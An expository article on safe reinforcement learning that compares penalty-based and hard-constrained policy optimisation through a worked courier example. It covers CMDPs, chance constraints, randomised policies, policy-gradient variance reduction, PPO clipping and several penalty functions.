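# Soft penalties and hard constraints in gradient-based policy optimisation

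## The problem: maximising value while keeping a cost under a limit

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward later. Engineers use it to control robots, play games and train language models, but reward is seldom the only thing they care about. A delivery robot should be quick without running into people, and a chatbot should be helpful without writing anything harmful. The designer can subtract a penalty for collisions or harmful text from the reward, or set a limit on them that the trained system has to respect. These two approaches are different mathematical problems and can have different answers.

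### Policies, rollouts and returns

For each delivery, a courier chooses whether to ride fast or slowly. A fast delivery earns a reward of 1 and causes an accident with probability 0.10. A slow one earns 0.6 and causes an accident with probability 0.01. The courier's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here there are two actions and only one situation, so a single number p, the probability of riding fast, describes the policy completely.

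Realistic policies are larger than the courier's. The policy is usually a neural network that takes in an observation and outputs action probabilities, as OpenAI's *Part 1* explains for beginners. Its adjustable weights, written θ, correspond to p in the courier example. Policy-gradient methods run the policy, use the runs to estimate which small change in θ would raise the reward, and make that change.

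One run of a policy from start to finish is a *rollout*; "trajectory" and "episode" mean the same thing. The courier's rollout is over after one action. A walking robot's may last a thousand steps, each consisting of a state (where the limbs are and how fast they move), an action (the forces at the joints), a reward and a new state. The standard model of this process is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a probability distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the system got there. The probability of a whole rollout τ is then the product of the chances along the way:

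P(τ) = ρ(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀, a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁, a₁) · …

Here ρ is the distribution of starting states, π is the policy, and P(s₁|s₀, a₀) is the probability that action a₀ in state s₀ leads to state s₁. Training changes only the π factors. The environment sets the rest, and the designer usually does not know them.

The *return* R(τ) is the total reward in one rollout. When rollouts are long or endless, researchers often multiply a reward received after t steps by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. This keeps an infinite sum finite and favours early rewards. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also read discounting as an assumption that the rollout has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step.

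Because both the policy and the environment involve chance, the same policy gives a different return each time it runs. A designer wants to know the average return under the conditions in which the system will work. This is the *deployment value*, J_R(θ) = E[R(τ)], where E is the expected value over all the rollouts that the policy could produce in use. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this expectation depends on the starting states and the transition probabilities as well as on the policy. They trained policies in simulation and then ran them on a humanoid robot and a small drone with no further training, so the transitions came from a simulator in training and from real hardware in deployment. Similarly, a courier who trains on dry roads and works on wet ones can expect a different number of accidents with the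 same p.

### A second quantity, and two ways to handle it

Call the second quantity the *cost*. Each rollout has a total cost as well as a return, and J_C(θ) is its expected value. For the courier the cost is 1 if there is an accident and 0 if there is none, so

J_R = 0.6 + 0.4p and J_C = 0.01 + 0.09p.

Riding fast more often raises both. The designer can now write down either of two problems:

- **Penalised:** maximise J_R(θ) − λ·J_C(θ).
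- **Constrained:** maximise J_R(θ) subject to J_C(θ) ≤ d.

The constrained version is a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. The standard reference is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), in which a single controller minimises one cost while keeping others under fixed bounds. Its examples are delays, losses and throughput. Current work on safe reinforcement learning still uses this form. For instance, *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) looks for the policy with the highest expected return among the *feasible* policies, those whose expected costs all lie within their limits.

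In the penalised problem, the designer chooses the coefficient λ, which sets how much reward is worth giving up to avoid one accident. If λ = 5, avoiding one accident is worth giving up the reward from five fast deliveries, and the accident rate follows from that choice. In the constrained problem, the designer instead chooses d, the limit on the accident rate, and the solution determines the trade-off between reward and accidents. For example, a transport authority that allows four accidents per hundred deliveries has specified d but not λ.

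Researchers still debate whether the right penalty weight could always replace a limit. Rich Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds, on one reading, that a single reward function can express any goal. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) points out that CMDPs directly contradict that reading, and that people find most real problems easiest to state with several objectives. Its examples include a self-driving car that must balance safety, efficiency and comfort.

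With d = 0.04, the courier must satisfy 0.01 + 0.09p ≤ 0.04, which means p ≤ 1/3. Reward rises with p, so the best choice is p = 1/3, with a value of 0.6 + 0.4/3 ≈ 0.733. Always riding slowly also meets the limit but earns only 0.6. Always riding fast would earn 1, but its accident rate of 0.10 is two and a half times the limit.

### Two things that "soft" can mean

In one common usage, a soft constraint is a penalty. *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2020) defines a hard constraint as one whose threshold the solution must respect, and a soft constraint as one that only worsens the objective when the solution crosses the threshold. The paper considers cases where crossing it is undesirable but not catastrophic. A robot that uses more energy than planned is inefficient, but it may still do its job, perhaps more smoothly. Sometimes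 the threshold is a guess. A product manager may ask that one metric improve while another drops by no more than about X per cent, with no assurance that any system can meet that limit. An algorithm that treats the limit as absolute may find no solution, which is the best argument for soft constraints in this sense.

The other usage keeps the limit as a constraint but allows a margin of error. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) distinguishes *relaxed feasibility*, which permits small violations, from *strict feasibility*, which permits none. If the courier's limit has a tolerance of 0.005, expected cost may reach 0.045, so p may rise to about 0.39 and the value to about 0.756. The accident rate could not go above 0.045, however large the reward for speed became. A penalty sets no such ceiling, because a large enough reward can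 outweigh the penalty for any number of accidents. Readers who meet the phrase "soft-constrained" therefore need to check which meaning the paper uses, since only a tolerance guarantees a limit on the cost.

### What a hard limit can govern

"Hard" describes how binding a limit is. It leaves open what the limit applies to, and here the literature offers a wide choice: Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count seven common formulations. Most are variations on limits of three strengths, which McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, sets side by side:

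- a limit on the average, E[C] ≤ d, where C is the total cost of one rollout;
- a limit on the probability of a bad run, P[C > B] ≤ δ, known as a chance constraint;
- a limit on every run, P[C ≤ B] = 1, known as an almost-sure constraint.

Each also has an "anytime" version, which applies to the running total at every moment and not just at the end. The difference matters only when costs can be negative, because the total can then exceed the limit and later fall back under it, as when a robot uses too much energy and then recharges.

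A limit on average cost guarantees little about any single run. A policy that does no damage in 99 runs and four units of damage in the hundredth has an average cost of 0.04, the same as a policy that does one unit of damage in four runs out of a hundred. Reinforcement-learning researchers have long worked with this distinction. Geibel's *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints* treats a bound on the expected cost and a bound on the probability that a single run exceeds the limit as alternatives. Mestres and colleagues stress that the two are not equivalent and that robotics often needs the second, for example a ceiling on the chance of hitting an obstacle at any point in a run.

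For the courier, the expected number of accidents equals the chance of an accident, because one delivery can contain at most one. If a rollout is instead a working day of ten independent deliveries, with p = 1/3 on each, the expected number of accidents per day is 0.4, but the chance of a day with at least one accident is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 0.335. The chance can never exceed the expected number, since every bad day contributes at least one accident to the count. Wachi and colleagues describe how researchers use this fact: chance constraints are difficult to handle directly, so they limit the expected count, which keeps the chance under the same limit. This sacrifices some reward. A limit of 0.4 on the chance of a bad day would let the courier ride fast on about 44 per cent of deliveries, while the same limit on the expected count allows 33. The method also needs an undiscounted count. With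 γ = 0.99, an accident at step 100 adds only 0.37 to the discounted total, so a limit on discounted accidents permits more accidents than the same limit on the undiscounted count.

A chance constraint counts only the first accident of the day, because that accident already makes the day a bad one, whereas an average limit counts every accident. Under a chance constraint, a courier who remembered crashing in the morning, and who cared only about earning the highest reward within the limit, would ride fast all afternoon.

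A limit on the total cost of every run can be turned into a limit on the cost of each step. If the total may not exceed B and no cost is negative, a run stays within the limit exactly when each new cost is no more than the remaining budget. Wachi and colleagues use this to show that a cumulative almost-sure limit is a special case of a step-by-step limit with a changing threshold. The state must then include the remaining budget so that the policy's actions can depend on it.

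How much the choice matters is easy to see in the single-delivery version of the courier:

| What the limit of 0.04 (or zero) governs | Best policy | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of accidents at most 0.04 | Fast with probability 1/3 | 0.733 |
| Probability of a run with an accident at most 0.04 | Fast with probability 1/3 | 0.733 |
| Accident risk of every single action at most 0.04 | Always slow | 0.6 |
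| No accident in any run | None exists | – |

The requirement of zero accidents in the last row has no solution, because even slow riding carries a risk of 0.01. The same is true of any problem where some risk is unavoidable. The limit in the third row rules out fast riding, because a fast delivery carries a risk of 0.10 no matter how rarely the courier makes one. The average limit allows a third of customers to get a fast delivery, provided that the other two thirds do not.

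Designers must also decide when the limit has to hold. Wachi and colleagues separate algorithms that aim for safety only after training has converged from those that also aim for it during training. An accident in a simulator does no harm, so only the finished policy matters. Training itself can cause harm in planetary exploration or medical treatment, which *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) mentions as applications.

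Most algorithms nevertheless limit the average cost, partly because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected return, so the same methods can estimate both. Average limits also make the problem easier to solve. When the states are finite and the transition probabilities are known, a linear program finds the best randomised policy in polynomial time. McMahan notes that under chance and almost-sure limits the exact problem is NP-hard even when the policy may randomise, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

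### Why the best constrained policy randomises

The courier's optimal policy has to choose its actions at random, whereas OpenAI notes that an MDP without constraints always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. Under the limit of 0.04, the only deterministic policy the courier may use is "always slow", which earns 0.133 less reward than the mixture. The loss can be much larger. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a two-state example in which allowing only deterministic policies can lose as much as the whole difference in value between the best policy and the worst.

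The amount of randomness needed is small. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* proves that, with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one would. For long-run average problems, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that randomising in more than K states is never necessary with K constraints. Under a single limit, even a policy for thousands of states can therefore be deterministic in all but one, where it chooses randomly between two actions, as the courier does.

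The right mixture depends on where runs begin. In the two-state example, a system starts on the left with probability β and can stay there or move right. Moving right earns reward but uses up the constrained quantity. For β above one half, the best probability of staying put is (2β − 1)/β, which is 1/3 when β is 0.6 and 2/3 when β is 0.75. An unconstrained MDP has a policy that is best from every starting state, but a constrained MDP may not. A policy tuned to the starting conditions of training can therefore be too risky or needlessly cautious when those conditions change in deployment.

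Randomising is also hard to defend to the people affected. According to the same essay, a company would probably struggle to justify choosing at random what a customer sees or how a car drives, because somebody will ask why the outcome happened and who is accountable for it. A courier with a memory could avoid randomising by riding fast on every third delivery, which gives the same long-run accident rate, but the customers who get those deliveries may not find this much easier to accept. Requiring a deterministic policy also makes the computation harder. Finding the best one is NP-hard with a single average limit, and with two limits even finding a feasible one is NP-hard. For a single limit, *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) shows that an algorithm can get close to the best deterministic policy in polynomial time. The algorithm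 cannot recover the reward lost by ruling out randomisation, and the best deterministic policy for a courier without a memory is still to ride slowly every time.

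## How rollouts estimate deployment value and its gradient

The deployment value is the average return over every rollout that a policy could produce, weighted by probability. For the courier, we can calculate it in one line of arithmetic. A walking robot has too many possible rollouts to add up, and its designer does not know their probabilities. The usual solution is to estimate the value with the Monte Carlo method, which means running the policy N times and averaging the returns.

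Ĵ_R = [R(τ₁) + R(τ₂) + … + R(τ_N)] / N

The hat marks an estimate. Each rollout is a draw from the same distribution that defines J_R, so the average is correct in expectation for any N. The typical size of its error is the *standard error*, s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the returns. At p = 1/3 the courier's returns have a standard deviation of about 0.19, so the estimate of the true value, 0.733, has a standard error of about 0.019 with 100 deliveries and 0.0019 with 10,000. Each extra decimal place requires a hundred times as many rollouts. The same rollouts also give an estimate of J_C, but it is noisier relative to its size because accidents are rare.

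The same scheme applies to language models. In the usual procedure, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers draw prompts from a dataset, let the model answer, score each answer with a reward model (a second network that predicts which answers people prefer), and average the scores. Each answer is one rollout, and developers normally leave out discounting.

The standard error is valid only for rollouts that were not used to choose the policy. If someone trains twenty policies and reports the highest of the twenty averages, that number will usually be too high. Re-estimating the chosen policy's value from a fresh batch of rollouts removes this bias.

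### From values to gradients

To improve the policy, training must find which change in θ would raise the value. It could run two nearby policies and keep the better one, but noise makes this slow. Raising the courier's p from 0.333 to 0.343 increases the value by 0.004 per delivery, and that difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 18,000 deliveries with each policy. Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver (2001), in *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation*, point out that the chance of picking the better policy approaches one half as the two policies get closer, however precise the individual estimates are. They found it far more robust to estimate the gradient itself and look for the point where it changes sign.

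Differentiating the sample average directly gets nowhere. The courier's returns are a list of 1s and 0.6s, and θ does not appear in them. It affects only how often each one turns up. The derivation therefore starts from the sum over all possible rollouts, J_R = Σ P_θ(τ) R(τ), in which only the probabilities depend on θ:

∇J_R = Σ R(τ) ∇P_θ(τ)

The symbol ∇ stands for the derivative with respect to every parameter in θ. Sampling cannot estimate this sum yet, because ∇P_θ(τ) is not a probability. But the derivative of log P is ∇P/P, so ∇P equals P·∇log P, and the sum becomes an expected value:

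∇J_R = Σ P_θ(τ) R(τ) ∇log P_θ(τ) = E[R(τ) ∇log P_θ(τ)]

The logarithm turns the product formula for P(τ) into a sum, in which only the terms for the policy's action probabilities contain θ. The derivatives of all the other terms are zero, which leaves

∇J_R = E[R(τ) · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

The method needs no model of the environment, because the designer observes the return and can compute ∇log π, called the *score*, from the policy network alone. Moving θ in the direction of the score makes the chosen action more likely. The environment affects the gradient estimate only through the rollouts. The reward does not have to be differentiable, so it can be a person's thumbs-up.

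Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. The algorithm collects a batch of rollouts, multiplies each rollout's return by the summed scores of its actions, averages the products and moves θ a small step in the resulting direction.

For the courier, let p be a logistic function of a single parameter, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), which is 2/9 at p = 1/3, so the true gradient is 0.4 × 2/9 ≈ 0.089. The score is 1 − p = 2/3 for a fast delivery and −p = −1/3 for a slow one, so a single fast delivery gives an estimate of 1 × 2/3 ≈ 0.667 and a single slow one gives 0.6 × (−1/3) = −0.2. Weighted by their probabilities, these estimates average to the true gradient. But the estimate from a slow delivery has the wrong sign, and two deliveries out of three are slow on average. A single estimate has a variance of about 0.167 and a standard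 deviation of about 0.41, which is more than four times the gradient.

### Reducing the variance

The slow deliveries point the wrong way because every reward is positive. REINFORCE makes whatever the courier does more likely, and only the average over many deliveries shows that riding fast should be reinforced more. Subtracting a *baseline* b from the return fixes this by reinforcing an action only when it does better than usual. Williams's original rule already included a baseline term. The baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the average score is always zero. Action probabilities sum to 1, so making some actions more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. For the courier, the average score is 1/3 × 2/3 − 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.

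With the mean return of 0.733 as baseline, a fast delivery gives (1 − 0.733) × 2/3 ≈ 0.178 and a slow one gives (0.6 − 0.733) × (−1/3) ≈ 0.044. Both estimates now have the correct sign. The variance falls to 0.0040, a 42-fold reduction, so 100 deliveries with the baseline are as informative as about 4,200 without it. A baseline of 0.867 works even better than the mean, because both kinds of delivery then give the same estimate, 0.089, and the variance is zero. In larger problems, no baseline removes all the variance, because returns also vary for reasons unrelated to the action being evaluated. The requirements for a baseline are modest. It can depend on the state but not on the action being evaluated, and it must be estimated.

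Longer rollouts add another source of noise. Suppose a rollout is a day of ten deliveries. The formula above multiplies the score of the tenth delivery by the whole day's earnings, although the tenth delivery cannot change what the courier earned on the first nine. *Reward-to-go* weights each action only by the rewards that follow it. This introduces no bias, but it helps only when some rewards arrive before the rollout ends, so it does not help a language model that receives a single reward at the end of its answer.

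| What multiplies each action's score | Variance, one delivery | Variance, day of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Whole return | 0.167 | 125 |
| Reward-to-go | 0.167 | 49 |
| Reward-to-go minus its mean | 0.0040 | 0.40 |
| *True gradient, for comparison* | *0.089* | *0.89* |

Without variance reduction, one day's estimate has a standard deviation of 11 around a gradient of 0.89. The courier would need to work more than 600 days before the standard error fell to half the gradient.

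In a problem with many states, a good baseline depends on the state, because a robot that has already lost its balance should expect less than one that is walking steadily. A *critic* is a second network that learns to predict the expected future return V(s) from each state. If it serves only as a baseline, a poor critic leaves more variance but causes no bias. Many algorithms go further and let the critic's prediction stand in for the rest of the rollout, weighting each action by

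rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

This estimates the action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. It removes all the randomness of later steps, and Lambert notes that exact advantages give the lowest variance theoretically possible. But the critic's errors enter the gradient, and collecting more rollouts does not average them out. When developers train a language model this way, the critic is also usually another large language model that they have to store and train.

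Baxter and colleagues control a similar trade-off with a single number, β, between 0 and 1. Their algorithm credits each reward to all the actions before it, with a weight that shrinks by a factor of β per step. A small β keeps the variance of the gradient estimate low but biases it by neglecting delayed consequences, while a β close to 1 reduces the bias but raises the variance. Even a small β causes little bias if the system's past soon stops affecting its behaviour. Some bias is tolerable because a small enough step in any direction within 90 degrees of the true gradient still raises the average reward. Baxter and colleagues contrast this with methods that derive actions from an approximate value function, where training the approximation better can make the policy worse.

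A language model can answer the same prompt several times, which allows a baseline that takes less computation. In REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, as Lambert describes it, the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other answers to that prompt. Suppose two of four answers to a mathematics problem are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. Each correct answer has a baseline of 1/3 and a weight of 2/3, and each wrong answer has a baseline of 2/3 and a weight of −2/3. Leaving out the answer's own reward keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. Including it would shrink the expected gradient by a quarter in a group of four, without changing its direction.

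Using the group average as a baseline removes the need for a critic, but the model has to generate several answers to each prompt. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Every token in an answer gets the same weight, whether it is part of the decisive step or filler. The attempts in a group must also start from the same state, which is easy to arrange with a prompt or a simulator but hard in the physical world.

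### Reusing old rollouts

All these estimates use rollouts of the current policy, so after each update the old rollouts no longer have the right distribution. *Importance weighting* corrects for this by weighting each old rollout by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. The transition probabilities cancel in this ratio, so again no model of the environment is needed.

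Suppose the courier has records from p = 1/3 and wants the value at p = 1/2. Fast deliveries get a weight of (1/2)/(1/3) = 1.5 and slow ones (1/2)/(2/3) = 0.75. The expected weighted average is 0.8, which is correct, but its variance per delivery is six times that of fresh deliveries at p = 1/2. If the courier wants the value at p = 0.9 instead, the variance is more than a hundred times that of fresh deliveries at p = 0.9, because the estimate depends almost entirely on the third of the records that were fast. The weights multiply over longer rollouts, so when the new policy has p = 1/2, a day of ten fast deliveries gets a weight of 1.5^10 ≈ 58.

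Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, reuses each batch for several updates and clips the ratio for each action separately to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Lambert explains that without such a limit, the updates can become destructively large when the ratio moves far from 1. With ε = 0.2, the fast deliveries in a batch collected at p = 1/3 stop pushing p upwards once it reaches 0.4, and the slow ones stop at about 0.47. Any further change requires new rollouts. Clipping introduces some bias, because the clipped objective is no longer the expected return.

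### When training measures a different value

A standard error describes sampling noise. It gives no warning when the rollouts come from conditions other than those of deployment.

Truncation is the simplest case. Training on an endless task has to stop somewhere, and the estimate then omits whatever would have followed. With γ = 0.99, the steps after the hundredth carry 37 per cent of the total discounted weight, while those after the five-hundredth carry less than 1 per cent. Without discounting, there is no such limit on how much the estimate can omit. For example, a gait that wears out a joint within an hour looks good in five-minute rollouts. Adding a critic's prediction at the cut fills the gap but introduces the critic's error. Baxter and colleagues avoid the cut by working from one continuous run. For tasks with a goal, they return the system to a random starting state each time it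 reaches the goal.

More rollouts do not correct errors in the simulator. Suppose rain raises the accident risk of a fast delivery from 0.10 to 0.15. At p = 1/3, a million simulated deliveries on dry roads give an estimated accident rate of 0.040 with a standard error of 0.0002. The true rate on wet roads is 0.057, and more dry-road data would not reveal it. Importance weights could correct the estimate if the designer knew the transition probabilities on both kinds of road, but then repairing the simulator would be easier. A language model's training prompts and reward model can cause the same problem. If users ask different questions, or the reward model scores the answers wrongly, the batch average can be precise and still be a poor estimate of how well the model serves people.

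Designers also create a gap on purpose. Policy-gradient methods need some randomness in order to try different actions, but engineers want controllers that are safe, reliable and traceable, and random ones often are not. A common practice is to train with noise and then switch it off. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, work out what this costs. They treat the random policy as a deterministic one plus noise of standard deviation σ, which enters either in every action or once per rollout in the policy's parameters. Switching off the noise changes the value by at most

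L · √d · σ

where L measures how strongly the value reacts to a small shift in actions or parameters, and d is the number of dimensions that receive noise. The best parameters for the noisy policy can therefore fall short of the best deterministic policy by up to twice this amount. Montenegro and colleagues also construct a case in which the loss is at least 0.28 times L√dσ, so the bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. L itself can grow with the square of 1/(1 − γ), which makes the guarantee weak for long tasks.

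As the training noise σ shrinks, the variance of the gradient estimate can grow as 1/σ², because tiny perturbations produce tiny differences in return, which are hard to distinguish from chance. With σ fixed, the number of samples in the guarantee grows as 1/ε³, where ε is the permitted error, but this leaves a gap proportional to σ. To close this gap, σ must shrink along with ε, and the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁵ if the environment responds smoothly to actions, or 1/ε⁷ under weaker assumptions. Halving the error then takes about 32 or 128 times as many samples, rather than 8 times as many. These are upper bounds, and they assume that training cannot get stuck at a policy much worse than the best.

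In experiments, Montenegro and colleagues trained simulated swimming, hopping and running robots with five noise levels, from a variance of 0.01 to one of 100, using 2,000 updates of 100 rollouts each. The best deterministic policy always came from an intermediate variance, either 1 or 10. Noise in the actions worked better for the hopper and the runner, whose policies have more parameters, and noise in the parameters worked better for the swimmer, which had longer rollouts. The theory explains why an intermediate noise level is best, but the paper acknowledges that its formula for σ is not a practical way to choose that level.

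Cost limits increase the bound on the gap. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, combine reward and costs in one objective, with a weight on each cost. This multiplies the bound on the gap by 1 plus the sum of the weights, and the bound on the gradient's variance by the square of that factor. Their guarantee for a random policy needs between 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶ samples, depending on the shape of the objective, and deploying the deterministic version raises this to between 1/ε⁶ and 1/ε⁸. Training without any noise looks worse still. They report a guarantee of order 1/ε¹⁸ for a method by Rozada and colleagues, which trains a deterministic policy from the start and relies on the environment for variety.

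Removing the action noise can also lower the cost. In one of the 2025 experiments, a control task with a cost on the actions, the policies trained with noise consistently met the limit once it was removed. This is expected if larger actions have a higher cost, since noise tends to make actions larger.

The theory assumes that actions can shift by small amounts, as riding speed could, but the courier has only two options, so the result does not apply to him. The obvious deterministic version of his policy always takes the likelier action. At p = 1/3 that means riding slowly every time, which meets the limit but gives up the extra reward. If the limit were 0.06 instead of 0.04, the best policy would have p ≈ 0.56. The same rule would then make every delivery fast, and the accident rate would be 0.10, which exceeds the limit.

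## Penalised objectives and why they are easier to optimise

A batch of rollouts gives estimates of two gradients, one for reward and one for cost, but an update can move θ in only one direction. A penalty determines that direction by subtracting a function of the cost from the value, which leaves a single number to maximise. Under a limit of 0.04, the courier's best policy is p = 1/3. Depending on the function chosen, maximising the penalised objective can produce that policy, one close to it, or one in which he always rides fast or always rides slowly.

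### Four penalties and the courier's answer to each

The simplest penalty is linear, λ·J_C with a fixed weight λ. Going from always slow to always fast adds 0.4 to the courier's reward and 0.09 to his accident rate, so the slope of the penalised objective in p is 0.4 − 0.09λ for every p. If λ is below 0.4/0.09 ≈ 4.44, he should always ride fast, and if it is above 4.44, he should always ride slowly. At exactly 4.44 every p is equally good, so no fixed λ makes p = 1/3 the unique optimum.

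The number 4.44 is the *Lagrange multiplier* of the courier's limit, the rate at which his best achievable reward rises as the limit loosens. Raising the limit from 0.04 to 0.05 would let him earn 0.044 more per delivery.

The other three penalties depend on how far the cost is from the limit. In the table, [x]₊ means x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, k is the penalty coefficient, and w is the barrier weight.

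| Penalty | Term subtracted from J_R | The courier's best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | λ·J_C | Always fast if λ < 4.44, always slow if λ > 4.44 |
| Quadratic | k·[J_C − d]₊² | Accident rate 0.04 + 2.22/k, for k above 37 |
| Exact | k·[J_C − d]₊ | Accident rate 0.04, for k above 4.44 |
| Logarithmic barrier | −w·log(d − J_C) | Accident rate 0.04 − 0.225w, for w below 0.13 |

The square of a small violation is tiny, so the *quadratic penalty* is nearly flat just above the limit, and a small enough violation always adds more reward than penalty. The courier speeds up until any further increase in the accident rate would add as much penalty as reward, which happens when 2k(J_C − d) = 4.44. With k = 100, his accident rate is 0.062, more than 50% above the limit, and p is 0.58. With k = 1,000, the rate is 0.042 and p is 0.36. A larger k brings the rate closer to the limit, but no finite k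 brings it down to the limit exactly. If k is below 37, the penalty is so weak that he always rides fast.

The *exact penalty* has a corner at the limit instead of a flat stretch. Below the limit the objective rises with p at a slope of 0.4, and above it the slope is 0.4 − 0.09k. When k exceeds 4.44, the second slope is negative and the maximum is at p = 1/3. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, prove more generally that if the coefficient is larger than the largest Lagrange multiplier, the policy that maximises the penalised objective also solves the constrained problem. The designer rarely knows the multiplier in advance, but choosing too large a coefficient does not move the solution. Too large a linear weight, by contrast, makes the courier ride slowly every time, because it keeps rewarding him for lowering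 a cost that is already within the limit.

However, a coefficient k barely above the threshold of 4.44 allows larger violations if training stops early. If the penalised objective is still 0.01 short of its maximum, the courier's accident rate can exceed the limit by as much as 0.01/(k − 4.44), which is 0.018 for k = 5 and 0.0018 for k = 10.

With the *logarithmic barrier*, the term log(d − J_C) falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit, so the courier stops before reaching it. With w = 0.01 he stops at p = 0.308, where his accident rate is 0.0378 and his value is 0.723, compared with 0.733 for the best policy. With w = 0.001 he stops at p = 0.331. The barrier keeps him within the limit, whereas the quadratic penalty lets him exceed it, but the barrier is undefined for a policy at or beyond the limit.

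These penalties have more in common than the formulas suggest. For any smooth penalty φ(J_C), the chain rule gives

∇[J_R − φ(J_C)] = ∇J_R − φ′(J_C)·∇J_C

At each update, a curved penalty acts as a linear one whose weight, φ′(J_C), changes with the cost. For the quadratic penalty the weight is 2k times the violation, and for the barrier it is w divided by the remaining room below the limit. At the courier's solutions these weights are 2 × 100 × 0.0222 and 0.01/0.00225, which both equal 4.44. With the exact penalty the weight jumps from 0 to k at the limit, a range that includes 4.44. All three give the right exchange rate without anyone calculating it beforehand, though the quadratic penalty needs some violation to do so and the barrier needs some room.

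### Penalising the average or penalising each run

All of this assumes that the penalty applies to the expected cost. Many implementations penalise each run and then take the average, which can be a different problem. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty*, Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020) train a controller for a batch bioreactor this way. For each simulated run, they square the amount by which the state exceeds its limit at each time step, and subtract the sum of these squares from the run's reward.

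Suppose the courier's employer instead applied the squared penalty to each delivery. A delivery with an accident has a cost of 1, which exceeds the limit of 0.04 by 0.96, or 0.92 when squared. A delivery without an accident has no violation. The average penalty is therefore 0.92k times the accident rate, which is again a linear penalty, and the courier always rides slowly for any k above 4.8. This fits what Petsagkourakis and colleagues warn about, that a large coefficient makes a policy over-conservative while a small one lets it ignore the constraint. A large coefficient on the average cost would have kept the courier near 1/3.

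They work run by run because they want a chance constraint that covers all the limits at once. They tighten each limit by a margin called a *backoff* and leave the coefficient unchanged. They then simulate runs to measure how often the controller stays within the original limits, and use a bisection search to scale the margins until the lower confidence bound on that frequency equals the target. The same method would help a courier under a quadratic penalty on the average. With k = 100 he overshoots by 0.022, so starting the penalty at 0.018 instead of 0.04 would put him on the limit.

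### An ordinary decision process

The usual theoretical argument for penalties is about linear penalties. Expectation is linear, so J_R − λJ_C is the expected total of r − λc over a rollout, where r and c are the reward and cost of each step. The penalised problem is therefore an unconstrained MDP with reward r − λc, so it has a deterministic optimal policy. If the transition probabilities are known, dynamic programming finds that policy by working backwards from the end of the task, one state at a time.

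A limit breaks this procedure when the policy has to be deterministic. Take a courier who visits three customers a day and must fix in advance which of them get a fast delivery. The extra rewards for speed are 0.66, 0.50 and 0.50, and the extra risks of an accident are 0.06, 0.05 and 0.05. Under a linear penalty he can decide about each customer separately, and rides fast whenever the extra reward exceeds λ times the extra risk. If instead the extra risks may add up to at most 0.10, the decisions depend on each other. The first customer offers the most reward per unit of risk, but serving that customer fast uses up so much of the budget that neither of the others fits, and the total is 0.66. The best schedule leaves the first customer out and earns 1.00. (No λ produces it, because any weight low enough to admit the second and third customers admits the first as well.)

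This is the knapsack problem. With three customers there are eight schedules to compare, and with fifty there are about 10¹⁵. McMahan attributes the difficulty to the same dependence. The value of a decision can depend on the costs of earlier decisions and of decisions in other branches of the task, so a single backward pass cannot determine it. *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* proves hardness differently, by showing that finding a closed tour that visits every point of a network exactly once, a classic NP-hard problem, is a special case of finding the best deterministic policy under constraints. McMahan adds that the deterministic problem is not continuous. A policy that picks one action in each state cannot change by a small amount, so there is no gradient to follow.

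McMahan's approximation algorithm swaps the objective and the constraint, looking for the lowest-cost deterministic policy whose value reaches a given target. Each state has a demand, which is the value the policy must still deliver from that state onward. Choosing an action also requires dividing the demand among the possible next states. This is a knapsack problem, which the algorithm solves approximately by processing those states one at a time. It rounds the demands to a coarse grid to keep their number manageable. Because it rounds values but keeps costs exact, the error affects only the reward, and the policy still meets its cost limit.

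The complexity argument supports penalties less than it seems to, because the difficulty comes from the ban on randomising. A courier who may randomise can ride fast to the first customer every day and use the remaining 0.04 of risk by riding fast to the second on four days out of five. He earns 1.06 on average, and a linear program finds this plan quickly. With randomising allowed, the constrained problem is therefore tractable too, and it is the problem the designer wanted to solve.

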